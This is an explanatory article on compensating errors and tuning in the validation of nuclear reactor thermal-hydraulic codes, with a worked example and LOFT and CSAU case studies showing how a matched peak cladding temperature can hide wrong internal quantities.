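# Compensating errors and tuning to integral data in thermal-hydraulic code validation

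## Reactor accident codes, their closure relations and the two kinds of test

Compensating errors are two or more errors whose effects on a chosen output cancel, so that the output looks right. They are a long-standing worry in nuclear safety analysis, where engineers use large computer programs to calculate how hot the fuel would get if a reactor lost its cooling water. Developers compare these programs with experiments, most of them much smaller than a reactor, because they cannot break the main pipe of a working power station as a test. A program can reproduce the highest temperature measured in an experiment even though its treatment of boiling or droplet flow is wrong. Engineers who assume from this agreement that the program is correct will trust it too much when they apply it to a plant.

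A thermal-hydraulic system code is a program that calculates the flow of water and steam and the temperatures throughout a reactor during an accident. Well-known examples are RELAP5 and TRAC, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed, and ATHLET, from the German reactor-safety organization GRS. The accident of most concern here is the loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), in which a broken pipe drains cooling water from the reactor.

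### A large-break LOCA

A pressurized water reactor keeps the water in its primary circuit liquid at temperatures up to 320 °C by holding it at about 15.5 megapascals (MPa), some 150 times atmospheric pressure. Its fuel is uranium oxide pellets inside long, thin zirconium alloy tubes, called cladding. Imperial College London's *Loss of coolant accident (LOCA) phenomena* gives the cladding temperature in normal operation as about 350 °C. The worst break that safety analysts assume completely severs one of the main pipes, so water escapes from both ends. In a modern four-loop plant, such a break opens two holes of 0.75 square meters each in a circuit that holds about 250,000 kg of water, according to Thermopedia, an online encyclopedia of heat transfer and fluid flow.

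The first phase is blowdown. In less than a second the pressure drops to about 11 MPa, at which the hottest water begins to boil. The pressure can then fall only as fast as steam and water escape through the break, and it takes about 25 seconds to reach 0.2–0.3 MPa. About 70 percent of the water would still be liquid at that point, enough to cover the core if it stayed in place, but steam forming throughout the circuit sweeps most of it out of the break.

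The fission reaction stops almost at once, but the rods dry out within a second and their cladding heats up quickly. Most of this first rise comes from heat already stored in the middle of the pellets, which spreads outward over a few seconds. Decay heat, which radioactive fission products keep releasing, would then drive the temperature up by tens of degrees per second and past 1,200 °C before blowdown was over. Water returning to the core prevents this. The pumps in the unbroken loops keep turning under their own inertia and push some water into the bottom of the core, and later some drains in from above. Even in the hottest regions, which stay dry, blowdown cooling removes about half of the heat.

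Refill comes next. Tanks called accumulators hold emergency water at about 4 MPa and discharge automatically once the circuit pressure falls below that. They start before blowdown has ended, so part of their water flows around the downcomer (the gap between the vessel wall and the core, through which water normally descends) and out of the break. The rest fills the bottom of the vessel in about ten seconds, while the rods above are surrounded by steam and heat up again.

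In the last phase, reflood, emergency water rises through the core and cools it. The cladding is at first too hot for water to wet, and a film of steam separates the two. A quench front, below which the rods are wet and cool, climbs the rods behind the rising water level. Boiling at the front sends a fast stream of steam and droplets upward, and this mixture is the only cooling the upper part of the core gets, so the temperature peaks near the top. The temperature there keeps rising early in reflood, until the front is close enough for the steam and droplets to stop the rise. According to Thermopedia, the whole core is quenched 150 to 300 seconds after the break.

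Reflood is also hard to calculate because it contains a feedback loop, in which faster flooding makes more steam and the steam slows the flooding. When the break is in a cold leg (a pipe that returns water to the vessel), steam leaving the core has to pass through a steam generator to reach the break. The droplets it carries evaporate there and add to the resistance. Pressure builds up above the core and holds back the water entering from below, which is called steam binding.

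### The temperature limit, and two ways to show that a plant meets it

The peak cladding temperature (PCT), the highest temperature that the cladding reaches anywhere in the core at any time, is the main safety figure in a LOCA analysis. The US regulation 10 CFR 50.46, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems* (eCFR), limits the calculated PCT to 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C or 1,477 K). Separate limits apply to the oxidation of the cladding and to the hydrogen it produces when it reacts with steam. The temperature is limited because, above roughly 1,200 °C, oxygen dissolves in the metal and spreads through it readily enough to leave the tubes brittle once they have cooled, as the NRC's *Establishing Analytical Limits for Zirconium-Based Alloy Cladding* (2026) explains.

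The limit applies to a calculated number, so the method of calculation matters. When the United States adopted the rule in January 1974, it also prescribed a method in an annex called Appendix K. The method was conservative, requiring pessimistic assumptions wherever knowledge was limited so that any error would overestimate the temperature. Years of experiments then showed how large the overestimate was. The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) reports that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than Appendix K methods gave, that the excess was restricting how some plants could operate, and that analysts were spending effort on assumptions they knew to be unphysical. In September 1988 the NRC amended the rule to let plant owners use either Appendix K or a best-estimate analysis, which tries to describe the accident realistically.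 Owners who choose a best-estimate analysis must also work out the uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits.

Another weakness of pessimistic assumptions was that a single one could introduce compensating errors. A thesis chapter entitled *Computer Simulation and Safety Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant* gives the example of an analyst who assumes too little drag between steam and water. The steam then lifts fewer droplets into the upper core, so the rods there lose less heat and the calculated temperature rises, as intended. But more water also stays in the system and fills the core sooner, and emergency water meets less resistance on its way in. Both of these effects lower the temperature, so the analyst cannot tell from the assumption alone whether it will raise or lower the PCT overall.

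In the conservative approach, an error on the hot side was tolerable and often deliberate. Under the NRC's guidance, a best-estimate model should predict the mean of the experimental data, not a bound on them, so errors in either direction matter and the case for the model depends much more on agreement with experiment. The regulation guards against cancellation in one place. Owners must report a change or error in an accepted method as significant if it moves the calculated PCT by more than 50 °F (28 °C), or if several add up to more than that. The eCFR text specifies that the sum uses absolute values, so errors of +40 °F and −40 °F count as 80 °F, though this helps only with errors that somebody has already found.

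These rules are under revision. On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed rewriting much of its licensing framework, Power Magazine reported. The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let owners make some changes to their analysis methods without the agency review now required, if they run an acceptable program for checking their models and quantifying the uncertainty. The owners' own validation would then matter more.

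### How a code is built

To set up a calculation, the user divides the reactor's pipes, vessel and pumps into a network of cells, a step called nodalization, and specifies each cell's volume, length and flow area. Most cells are one-dimensional, meaning the code keeps a single average value of each quantity over a pipe's cross-section. Within each cell, the code applies the conservation of mass, momentum and energy separately to steam and water, which gives six equations. Lecture notes from Seoul National University list the six corresponding unknowns as two velocities, two enthalpies (a measure of heat content), the pressure, and the void fraction, which is the share of a volume occupied by steam.

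Six equations for six unknowns sounds sufficient, but it is not. Take the momentum equation for steam flowing up a vertical channel, leaving out some smaller terms:

$$\alpha\rho_g\left(\frac{\partial u_g}{\partial t}+u_g\frac{\partial u_g}{\partial z}\right)=-\alpha\frac{\partial p}{\partial z}-\alpha\rho_g g-F_w-F_i$$

Here α is the void fraction, ρ_g the density of the steam, u_g its upward velocity, p the pressure and g the acceleration of gravity. The equation is Newton's second law, with mass times acceleration on the left and forces on the right. The last two forces are friction at the wall, F_w, and the drag that the water exerts on the steam, F_i, and nothing in Newton's law supplies a value for either. The drag depends on how much surface the water presents and in what shape, and the code discarded that information when it replaced everything in the cell with averages. Someone has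 to provide F_i in terms of quantities that the code does know. If the water consists of round droplets of diameter d moving at velocity u_l, the usual expression is

$$F_i=\frac{3}{4}\,\frac{C_D}{d}\,(1-\alpha)\,\rho_g\,|u_g-u_l|\,(u_g-u_l)$$

where C_D is a drag coefficient that comes from experiments. The droplet diameter needs an equation of its own, also from experiments.

An equation of this sort is a closure relation. It supplies a quantity that the conservation laws leave undetermined, and engineers usually fit it to data. The droplet formula shows how errors can cancel. It contains C_D and d only as a ratio, so a drag coefficient 30 percent too high and a diameter 30 percent too large give exactly the right drag. The calculated cooling is still wrong, because droplets evaporate from their surface and a given volume of liquid has less surface when the droplets are larger.

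A LOCA calculation needs closure relations at every stage. During blowdown, the critical flow model matters most. Once the pressure inside is far enough above the pressure outside, the flow through the break reaches a maximum that no longer depends on the outside pressure, and this maximum determines how fast the reactor empties. Condensation relations determine how quickly cold emergency water absorbs the steam it meets, and therefore how much of the water gets past the break. During reflood, the outcome depends on interfacial drag, droplet size and wall heat transfer. Wall heat transfer follows different laws for boiling on a wet surface, for a surface covered by a film of steam, and for steam carrying droplets.

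Codes differ in how many conservation equations they solve. ATHLET lets the user choose between the six-equation scheme and a five-equation one, in which steam and water share a momentum equation and a fitted relation supplies the difference in their speeds (Hollands, Buchholz and colleagues, *ATHLET 3.5 Validation*, 2025). In COBRA/TRAC, Thurgood, Kelly and colleagues added a set of equations for droplets, separate from those for the continuous liquid. This represents reflood more closely but requires more closure relations, because the code must calculate how fast droplets form and settle.

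The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), the plan its staff follow when they examine a code, treats the conservation equations as exact within the assumptions used to derive them. Closure relations are often approximations that hold over a much narrower range. Its example is Newton's law of cooling, which makes the heat flow from a surface proportional to the temperature difference between the surface and the fluid. The law fails when thermal radiation becomes important, but the energy equation that uses it remains valid.

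Closure relations also differ in origin, and *Computer Simulation and Safety Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant* sorts them into three groups. An empirical relation is a curve fitted to measurements, accurate within the range of the experiments but doubtful outside it. A mechanistic relation starts from a proposed physical mechanism and uses data only to test it, which gives some reason to extrapolate if the mechanism is right. A semi-empirical relation starts from a mechanism but has parameters adjusted to match the data, so those parameters compensate for whatever the mechanism leaves out. Real codes use all three, so fitting is an ordinary part of code development and fitted numbers do not by themselves indicate a problem.

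### Separate-effects tests and integral tests

Verification checks whether a code solves its equations correctly, for example whether the answer converges as the mesh cells get smaller. Validation compares the answer with measurements. A code can pass verification and still fail validation. Hollands and colleagues add that the accuracy needed is a matter of judgment and depends on the question.

Validation uses two kinds of experiment. The first, a separate-effects test, studies one component or process under controlled conditions. FEBA, a German reflood experiment, is a typical example. Electrically heated rods stand in for fuel, the experimenters set the power, the pressure and the rate at which water enters from below, and thermocouples record how the cladding heats up and quenches. Because the experimenters set the flooding rate, feedback from steam binding cannot affect the result, and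 a modeler can examine heat transfer in the bundle without also having to model the pumps, the break and the steam generators correctly.

An integral test is an experiment on a scaled model of the whole reactor system, in which many processes act together. The best-known facility is LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Test), a small nuclear reactor in Idaho built for LOCA experiments. Its test L2-3 began at 36.7 megawatts, about one percent of the thermal power of a large commercial reactor. The hottest rods dried out about a second after the break and peaked at 914 K, roughly 640 °C, after five seconds, so the highest temperature came during blowdown rather than reflood. Water flowing back through the core then rewetted it, long before the emergency systems had refilled the vessel. Engineers first saw this early quench, which removes much of the fuel's stored heat, at LOFT. Because the behavior of the whole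 circuit produced it, a test on a rod bundle with an imposed flooding rate could not have revealed it.

The NRC expects both kinds of test. Separate-effects tests show whether individual models are adequate and how uncertain they are, while integral tests show whether the code captures how processes and components interact. GRS divides the work in much the same way. Hollands and colleagues check single models of ATHLET against separate-effects tests at full or at least large scale, including FEBA and two other reflood series. They check the code as a whole against integral tests and records from real plants. They selected about 100 integral tests, chosen where possible so that each phenomenon appears in at least two facilities of different size.

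A comparison with an integral test rarely gives a simple pass or fail. Sandia National Laboratories ran RELAP5 against LOFT test L2-5, a large-break experiment, and found that the code correctly predicted the pressure, break flow and peak cladding temperature in the early part of the accident, but got the slowing of the pumps wrong. Pumps help send water back into the core as they slow during blowdown, so a reader who saw only the temperature would have missed an error in a process that helps determine it. Agreement on the temperature cannot show whether another error compensated for the one in the pumps.

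### Tuning, calibration and blind prediction

Compensating errors can arise by chance, as when a code that leaves too little water in the core also overestimates how well steam cools the rods. They can also result from tuning, which means adjusting models, options or the division of the system into cells until a calculation matches a known test result. Suppose a code models steam cooling correctly but leaves too little water in the core, and so predicts a PCT 100 degrees too high for an integral test. A developer who raises the steam cooling until the PCT agrees has added a second error to offset the first. The NRC warns its reviewers that a good PCT obtained from poor intermediate quantities often indicates this kind of tuning, and cites a large-break calculation that predicted the reflood temperatures correctly despite an incorrect void fraction in the core.

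Analysts can tune a calculation to a test only if they know the result, so validation distinguishes blind calculations, made before the analysts have seen the result, from open calculations, made afterwards. A blind calculation can be made before or after the test itself. Before the test, analysts have to guess the exact starting conditions, and the guess may cause some of the disagreement with the measurements. Organizers of a comparison can avoid this by running the test and handing out the measured starting conditions while holding back the results. A team that has spent years adjusting its model to earlier experiments in one facility can still do well in a blind calculation there for reasons that will not hold anywhere else.

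Adjusting a model to data is not improper in itself, since semi-empirical closure relations could not exist without it. Legitimate calibration and tuning may use the same arithmetic, but they differ in whether the adjusted model has independent support and whether the developer then counts the match as validation. A developer who scales the interfacial drag to fit measured void fractions in a rod bundle has direct evidence about drag. If the developer then keeps that value fixed and calculates a LOFT experiment, the comparison is a real test of the code. Another developer might scale the same drag by the same factor because it makes the calculated peak temperature match the LOFT measurement. Only the LOFT result supports that choice, so listing the match as validation counts the same data twice.

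The same applies to the number of cells. An analyst may use twenty cells in the core because the answer stops changing beyond twenty, or because twenty happens to give the measured temperature. The input files would be identical, and only a record of how the analyst chose the number would show which reason applied.

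## Why a correct peak temperature does not show that the parts are correct

A code calculates the peak cladding temperature from many intermediate quantities, and more than one combination of their values gives the same temperature. The following example shows this with two quantities. Its numbers are invented, and it leaves out thermal radiation, the heat of oxidation and much else that matters in a real core.

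### Two errors that cancel

Take a patch of cladding high in the core during reflood, where steam and droplets carry the heat away. If the temperature changes slowly, the heat leaving the surface nearly equals the heat arriving from the fuel inside, which engineers call quasi-steady cooling. Then

$$T=T_s+\frac{q}{h},\qquad h=A\,x$$

T is the cladding temperature, T_s the coolant temperature, q the heat flux (the heat leaving each square meter per second) and h the heat transfer coefficient. The liquid fraction x is the share of the volume that liquid occupies, or one minus the void fraction. The closure coefficient A sets how much cooling a given amount of liquid provides. Suppose T_s is 400 K, roughly the boiling point at the low pressure of reflood, and q is 77 kW/m².

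The true value of A is 1,000 W/m²K and the true liquid fraction is 0.10, so h is 100 W/m²K and the cladding is at 400 + 770 = 1,170 K. In the code, A is 500 W/m²K and the liquid fraction is 0.20, which give the same h and the same cladding temperature. The code overestimates the amount of liquid by a factor of two and underestimates how well the liquid cools by the same factor.

If conditions change the true liquid fraction, the code's prediction depends on how its error in that fraction varies. The table shows two possibilities, one in which the code always overestimates the liquid fraction by 0.10 and one in which it always predicts twice the true value.

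| True liquid fraction | True temperature | Code, liquid always 0.10 too high | Code, liquid always doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 785 K | 913 K | 785 K |
| 0.10 | 1,170 K | 1,170 K | 1,170 K |
| 0.05 | 1,940 K | 1,427 K | 1,940 K |

At a liquid fraction of 0.05, the code with the constant offset predicts a temperature 50 K below the regulatory limit of about 1,477 K, while the true temperature is more than 450 K above the limit. For any true liquid fraction between about 0.043 and 0.071, this code predicts that the cladding is below the limit when it is above it.

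The top row also matters. Suppose an analyst had tested this code only at 0.10 and 0.20. The code would have matched one measurement exactly and overestimated the other by 128 K, so the analyst would naturally conclude that it is either accurate or pessimistic. But in the drier condition it underestimates the temperature by 513 K, which is the dangerous direction.

The doubled liquid causes no such trouble, because half of A times twice x gives the right product in every condition. Errors keep cancelling as conditions change only if they vary together. In the drag formula, for example, errors in the drag coefficient and droplet diameter cancel if both values are too high by the same percentage everywhere. But errors that cancel in one output can still affect others. A code with twice the true amount of liquid would predict that it takes about twice as long to boil it all away at the same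 power.

### What one more measurement adds

Measuring the liquid fraction in the original test would have revealed the errors in both the liquid fraction and A, without a second test or a change in conditions. The experimenters would have found a liquid fraction of 0.10, where the code has 0.20. Because the matching temperature fixes h at 100 W/m²K, A must then be 100/0.10 = 1,000, not 500.

The comparison has to use the liquid fraction, because the liquid does the cooling. Test reports often give the void fraction instead, which here is 0.90 in the experiment and 0.80 in the code. These values differ by only 11 percent, but the corresponding liquid fractions, 0.10 and 0.20, differ by a factor of two.

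Under the NRC's review plan, developers must compare predictions with all the important measured variables, to show that a good prediction of one does not come from compensating errors. In the two-quantity example, this comparison is enough to show whether errors are compensating, provided that h really is A times x. But a system code has many more quantities, and experimenters can measure only some of them.

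### Counting the errors that a match leaves free

Correct models will predict the right temperature, but incorrect models can too, so a match does not prove that the models are correct. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, made this objection to claims that anyone had validated a model of a natural system. They argued that model results are never unique, so agreement with observation can only partially confirm a model. This applies fully to a test rig. Their other argument, that natural systems are never closed, is less of a problem for a rig because the experimenters control its inflows and power.

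A little algebra shows how much a match leaves open. Suppose a code contains n models with small errors δ₁ to δₙ. Near a match, the error in the temperature is approximately

$$\delta T=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,\delta_i$$

where the sensitivity sᵢ is the change in temperature per unit of error in model i alone. In the example, with errors expressed as fractions, both sensitivities are −770 K. Raising either A or the liquid fraction by one percent lowers the temperature by 7.7 K. A match therefore requires only that the two fractional errors add up to zero. Two perfect models satisfy that, and so do errors of +10 and −10 percent. (Halving and doubling are too large for this approximation, but they cancel exactly because A and x multiply.)

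With n errors, matching one output fixes one combination of them and leaves n − 1 free. In real codes n is large. TRACE, the NRC's successor to TRAC and RELAP5, lets users adjust 36 parameters of its physical models, according to Wu, Kozlowski and colleagues (2018) in *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process*. Most barely affect any given result. Wu and colleagues kept only five for steady void fractions in a rod bundle, including two for interfacial drag. Matching a single number would still leave four combinations of those five undetermined.

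A second integral test supplies a second equation, but it helps only if its sensitivities are not proportional to those of the original test. Suppose the test in the example is repeated with the heat flux raised to 100 kW/m² and the liquid fraction unchanged. The true and calculated temperatures are now both 1,400 K. Each of the two sensitivities changes from −770 K to −1,000 K, so the new equation is the old one multiplied by a constant.

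This result satisfies the usual rule that validation should rely on data not already used in calibration (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). The analysts could even have made the calculation blind. The code successfully predicted the effect of power, but the result provides no evidence about A or the liquid fraction separately. For the same reason, a hundred thermocouples in one test do not provide a hundred independent constraints if they all respond to the errors in the same proportions.

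A second test at a different liquid fraction can reveal errors that cancel in the first. Suppose the code has a fractional error in A and a constant offset in the liquid fraction. At a liquid fraction of 0.10, the temperature is 10 times as sensitive to the offset as to the error in A; at 0.05, it is 20 times as sensitive. The code can then match both temperatures only if both errors are zero. If the liquid fraction is instead wrong by a constant factor, the temperature is equally sensitive to the two errors in both tests, so errors that cancel in one also cancel in the other. The value of a second test therefore depends on the form of the error, which nobody knows in advance. Comparing the predicted liquid fraction with a measurement avoids this problem because it reveals the error in the liquid fraction regardless of any error in A.

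*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) gives a formal version of this condition for a model with q unknown parameters and q different regions of test conditions. It uses a square matrix whose entries measure how strongly an error in each parameter shifts the model's mismatch with reality, averaged over each region. The proof that data can determine the parameters requires this matrix to have a nonzero determinant, which rules out proportional rows. It also requires the analyst to specify the model's average remaining error in each region beforehand, so the proof does not show that the data alone are enough.

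Almost proportional sensitivities are nearly as bad as proportional ones. If the second test in the example had a true liquid fraction of 0.09, the true temperature would be 1,256 K and the code with the constant offset would give 1,211 K. An analyst could easily attribute the 45 K discrepancy to the thermocouples or to differences between test runs, even though A is wrong by a factor of two.

### Why correcting one error can make a code look worse

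Analysts often examine a code by changing one parameter at a time. In the example, raising only A from 500 to its true value lowers the calculated temperature from 1,170 K to 785 K, while correcting only the liquid raises it to 1,940 K. Each correction removes the agreement, so the results seem to support both wrong values.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns in the current edition of its guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* that changing one parameter at a time can mislead, because the results may not reflect the compensating or cumulative effects of several parameters changing together.

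Compensating errors can be hard to remove. If a developer improves the droplet model, the code may match a well-known integral test less closely, and the developer will be tempted to drop the improvement. The change also makes the old validation record unreliable. The NRC wants developers to run every assessment case with the same frozen version of the method, because even small changes can alter results that nobody expected them to affect.

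### Does a wrong model matter if its output is right?

Within the range of the tests, an engineer can reasonably accept a wrong liquid fraction as long as the code predicts the peak temperature correctly, since that is the code's purpose. If experiments cover a set of conditions closely and a new case lies among them, the agreement between calculated and measured temperatures is evidence for the new prediction, whether or not the parts are correct. The code with the constant offset is never wrong by more than about 45 K while the true liquid fraction stays between 0.09 and 0.11. Someone who needed predictions only in that range could use it, with an allowance for the error.

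The reply fails outside the tested range. O'Hagan (2016) shows this in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* with an object that warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. A simple model describes the object's temperature with two parameters, an initial heating rate and a cooling parameter. O'Hagan generated the data from a slightly different curve, so the model was wrong in a known way. The true curve has an initial heating rate of 10 and peaks at 12.17 (the example has no units). He fitted the model to 91 observations from each of three periods.

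| Period of the observations | Fitted heating rate (true value 10) | Predicted peak (true value 12.17) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.57 | 19.42 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 11.11 | 14.75 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 12.77 | 11.85 |

The true peak comes at time 2.24, so only the set of observations from 0.4 to 4 includes it. The fit to that set gets the peak nearly right but has the least accurate heating rate of the three, with an error of 28 percent. The fit to the earliest observations has the most accurate heating rate, but it has to extrapolate to reach the peak and overshoots it by 60 percent. Choosing a model by peak temperature alone would therefore select the one with the worst heating rate, and the 28 percent error would carry over to any other use of that rate.

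More data of the same kind do not help. In a second example, O'Hagan fits a straight line to the output of a machine that loses some work to friction. The machine's true efficiency at low effort is 0.65. With unlimited data, the estimate converges to 0.565 for one range of effort and 0.529 for a higher range. In each case the statistical uncertainty shrinks to zero around a wrong value. A correction term for the model's own error, known as model discrepancy, makes predictions reliable between the data points, but O'Hagan finds that it provides no information far beyond them. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) likewise finds that popular calibration methods generally interpolate well but do not extrapolate well.

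Li and Xiong accurately predicted how multilayer mirrors for chip manufacturing behave at temperatures far above those in their data. They credit this to more accurate estimates of the physical parameters, so their success is some evidence that getting the parts right helps a model predict conditions outside its data.

A reactor calculation is almost always an extrapolation in size, because integral test facilities are much smaller than the plant. The NRC therefore compares the two using dimensionless ratios, such as the ratio of one force to another. A plant far larger than any test facility may still lie inside the tested range of those ratios, which is a good reason to trust scaled tests. However, the comparison covers only the ratios that analysts have identified as important, and the NRC accepts that building a facility that preserves all of them is difficult, if not impossible. Records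 from real plants do not make up for these limits, because plant instruments rarely give enough detail to test individual models.

The closure relations have a similar problem. Their developers checked each one against particular experiments, but Wu and colleagues point out that users no longer know how accurate a relation is when a code uses it to model a different system.

Compensating errors also make it harder to notice that a calculation has left the tested range. When the true liquid fraction in the example halves from 0.10 to 0.05, the code with the constant offset calculates a fall from 0.20 to 0.15. An analyst who checks the code's output sees the liquid fraction drop by a quarter, which may look like a small departure from the test conditions.

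### Why a conservative part does not make a conservative whole

Making one closure relation pessimistic does not guarantee that a code errs in the safe direction, as the worked example shows. The code's A is half the true value, so it underestimates the cooling by a factor of two for any given amount of liquid. In isolation this is very conservative, yet at a true liquid fraction of 0.05 the code with the constant offset still predicts a temperature 513 K too low.

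There the optimistic error was in a separate part of the code. A single conservative choice can also defeat itself, because it usually affects the temperature by several routes. If a choice c changes several internal quantities y₁, y₂ and so on, its total effect is

$$\frac{dT}{dc}=\sum_j\frac{\partial T}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{dc}$$

An analyst who calls the choice conservative has usually looked at only one term of this sum. To use invented numbers again, assuming too little drag might raise the calculated temperature by 120 K through the loss of droplets, but lower it by 90 K through the extra water and by 60 K through that water's easier entry. The "conservative" assumption would then lower the calculated temperature by 30 K.

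Even assuming a higher reactor power may not give hotter fuel in the calculation. In the 2009 edition of its guide, since superseded, the IAEA pointed out that in a small-break accident a high assumed power may raise the level of the steam-water mixture in the core. Vigorous boiling swells the water with bubbles, so it covers more of the fuel, and the calculated peak temperature may no longer be conservative.

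The signs can also change with time. The current edition of the IAEA guide cautions that an assumption may be conservative early in an accident but not later, and that separate conservative assumptions may cancel each other. Inputs that are pessimistic for one safety limit may not be for another. For particularly important results, the guide recommends a confirming best-estimate calculation that quantifies its uncertainties.

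Regulators therefore assess the calculation as a whole. The NRC will accept less validation for a change to a method that is very conservative overall, but the applicant must quantify that overall conservatism for the particular application. A pessimistic heat transfer relation is not enough, because other parts of the method may be optimistic. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* says that the analysis needs to be conservative overall, not in every element, and that combining conservative inputs can easily produce a ridiculous answer.

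Some analysts instead assume pessimistic plant conditions, at the edge of what the operating rules allow, and argue that this leaves enough margin for any errors in the code. Mesmous (2011), in *Approach to Conservative Deterministic Safety Analysis for Design Basis Accidents*, objects that analysts generally do not know how large those errors are, so they cannot tell whether the margin covers them. In the drier condition of the worked example, the margin would have to exceed 500 K, but analysts could not learn this from the matched test, where the temperature error was zero.

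## Integral tests matched with wrong internal quantities

The NRC's review plan takes its example of a good reflood PCT with a wrong void fraction from NUREG/CR-5249, a 1989 report on quantifying the uncertainty of a large-break calculation. The report demonstrates a method called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU). *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) outlines the method. Analysts first rank the physical processes by importance. They then freeze the code and estimate how far each important process could move the PCT. The demonstration used version 14.3 of TRAC-PF1/MOD1 and a large cold-leg break in a four-loop Westinghouse plant.

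During reflood, the temperature probably depends on void fraction enough for an error in it to matter. Boyack and colleagues cite an early study in which analysts removed five pessimistic Appendix K assumptions one after another. The reflood peak temperature fell by about 390 K in total, while the blowdown peak hardly changed. Three of the assumptions concerned where the water goes, including how much bypasses the core and how much falls back from the space above. The other two concerned decay heat and the reaction of the cladding with steam.

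The errors could cancel in two physical ways. Suppose the code overestimates the drag between steam and water. The steam then lifts too much water into the upper core, so the calculated void fraction there is too low and the rods get too much cooling. A heat transfer relation that gives too little cooling for a given amount of water would offset this. But the drag error can also offset itself, because the extra droplets add to steam binding and slow the emergency water. An accurate PCT with an inaccurate void fraction therefore suggests that something is cancelling, but it does not show which models are wrong, or even that more than one is. To find out, an analyst would have to correct the void fraction, repeat the calculation and see how much the PCT changed.

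### Two errors of opposite sign during refill

The CSAU demonstration quantified two errors in the refill phase that partly cancel. In *Bias in Peak Clad Temperature Predictions Due to Uncertainties in Modeling*, Rohatgi, Neymotin and colleagues estimated the errors in TRAC-PF1/MOD1's predictions of the time needed to refill the bottom of the vessel. During refill the rods lose almost no heat, so the longer it lasts, the higher the reflood PCT. The team converted each timing error into a temperature error by multiplying it by the cladding's heat-up rate.

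To find the timing errors, they compared TRAC with data from the Upper Plenum Test Facility, which reproduces a reactor's downcomer and upper plenum at full scale. TRAC took too long to deliver emergency water to the bottom of the vessel, which made the PCT 19 K too high. The code also did not model the nitrogen dissolved in the accumulator water. The nitrogen would lengthen refill, so omitting it made the PCT 9.9 K too low. If the two errors add, TRAC's PCT is about 9 K too high, and a comparison of temperatures would show less than half of the larger error. Correcting only the water delivery would leave the PCT 9.9 K too low, an error of about the same size but in the unsafe direction.

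This is demonstrated compensation because each error was estimated separately, but the amounts are small and neither estimate is exact. There were few data on how much steam it takes to hold the water back. The nitrogen estimate came partly from running TRAC with and without nitrogen and partly from bounding calculations, so it depends on the code being examined.

### A small break that hardly tested the cladding temperature

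In December 1980, the operators of LOFT ran test L3-6, which simulated a break in a 4-inch pipe of a commercial plant, and left the main coolant pumps running for about 40 minutes. In the Sandia National Laboratories report *RELAP5 Assessment*, Kmetyk (1983) calculated the test with cycle 14 of RELAP5/MOD1. The calculated cladding temperatures and amount of coolant left in the system agreed closely with the measurements. But in the calculation, the early break flow was about 25 percent too high, the system lost pressure about 18 percent too fast, and the decay heat was about 20 percent too low.

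The calculated cladding temperature matched the experiment because it was insensitive to errors in the void fraction, not because errors cancelled. Wet cladding stays close to the boiling temperature of the water, which depends only on the pressure. By the end of the test, steam filled about 90 percent of the system, but the pumps kept enough water moving through the core to keep the rods wet. RELAP5 treated a rod as wet until the void fraction next to it reached 0.96, so below that threshold even a large error in the void fraction would have left the cladding temperature almost unchanged. Some cells in the calculation reached 0.95 and stayed cool. One briefly passed 0.96 and dried out, which did not happen in the experiment.

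The coolant inventory is a more interesting case. Its value M at time t is

$$M(t)=M_0+\int_0^t\left(W_{\text{in}}-W_{\text{out}}\right)dt'$$

where M₀ is the starting mass, W_in the flow of emergency water and W_out the flow through the break. Because the inventory depends on the accumulated difference, too much outflow early can offset too little later. Kmetyk's results fit this pattern. The calculated inventory was slightly low for the first 500 seconds and slightly high for the last 400, when the calculated break flow had probably fallen below the real one.

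Feedback also tended to correct the inventory. When the calculated pressure is too low, less coolant leaves through the break and the pumps inject more emergency water. This part of the agreement comes from the physics of the system and needs no second modeling error.

The size of the break flow error is uncertain. The measurements had an uncertainty of 15 percent for most of the test, so if the true flow was 15 percent above the reading, the code's flow was only about 9 percent too high. There were no readings for the first 50 seconds, when the flow was greatest. Kmetyk argued that the good match in inventory made a large error in break flow unlikely. That is reasonable if the inventory measurement is sound, but she had to read it from a small published graph, and the oscillations in the graph did not seem to support the stated uncertainty of 50 kg.

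The calculation matched the experiment closely over most of the test but finished with 890 kg of coolant, against 650 kg in the experiment. The 240 kg difference is small compared with the several tonnes in the system at the start, but it is more than a third of what remained in the experiment, and the remaining water determines what happens when the pumps stop.

The operators then stopped the pumps, which began a second test, L8-1. The water settled, the core dried out and the hottest thermocouple reached 637 K. RELAP5 calculated a peak of 561 K. The calculated peak was lower partly because the code models a typical rod, and the average reading at the hottest level was about 601 K. Kmetyk attributed most of the shortfall to the low decay heat, with smaller contributions from the excess water, the lower starting temperature, early injection of emergency water and pumps that slowed down too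 gradually. The decay heat had also been wrong throughout L3-6, but the error did not show in the cladding temperature while the rods were wet.

### A good peak temperature from an average rod

Sandia's calculation of the large-break test L2-5 predicted the early PCT well but the pump speed badly, so a second error might have compensated for the pump error. In a later report, also titled *RELAP5 Assessment*, Thompson and Kmetyk (1984) replaced part of the pump data with curves from L3-6 and forced water to clear from the pipe leading to the pumps at the right time. The early pump speeds improved, but the overall behavior of the system did not change significantly. The pump error had little effect in this test, so the good early PCT prediction did not depend on a second error compensating for it.

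Other errors did matter, even though the calculated PCT of 1,105 K was only 28 K above the measured 1,077 K. The calculated peak came at about 10 seconds, during blowdown, while the measured peak came at about 30 seconds, near the start of reflood. This timing error is less serious than it sounds, because the hottest measured temperatures were almost level between those times. The two peaks also aren't directly comparable, because the calculation treated all the rods as average ones, while the measurement came from the hottest thermocouple in a core whose central rods produced much more power than the others.

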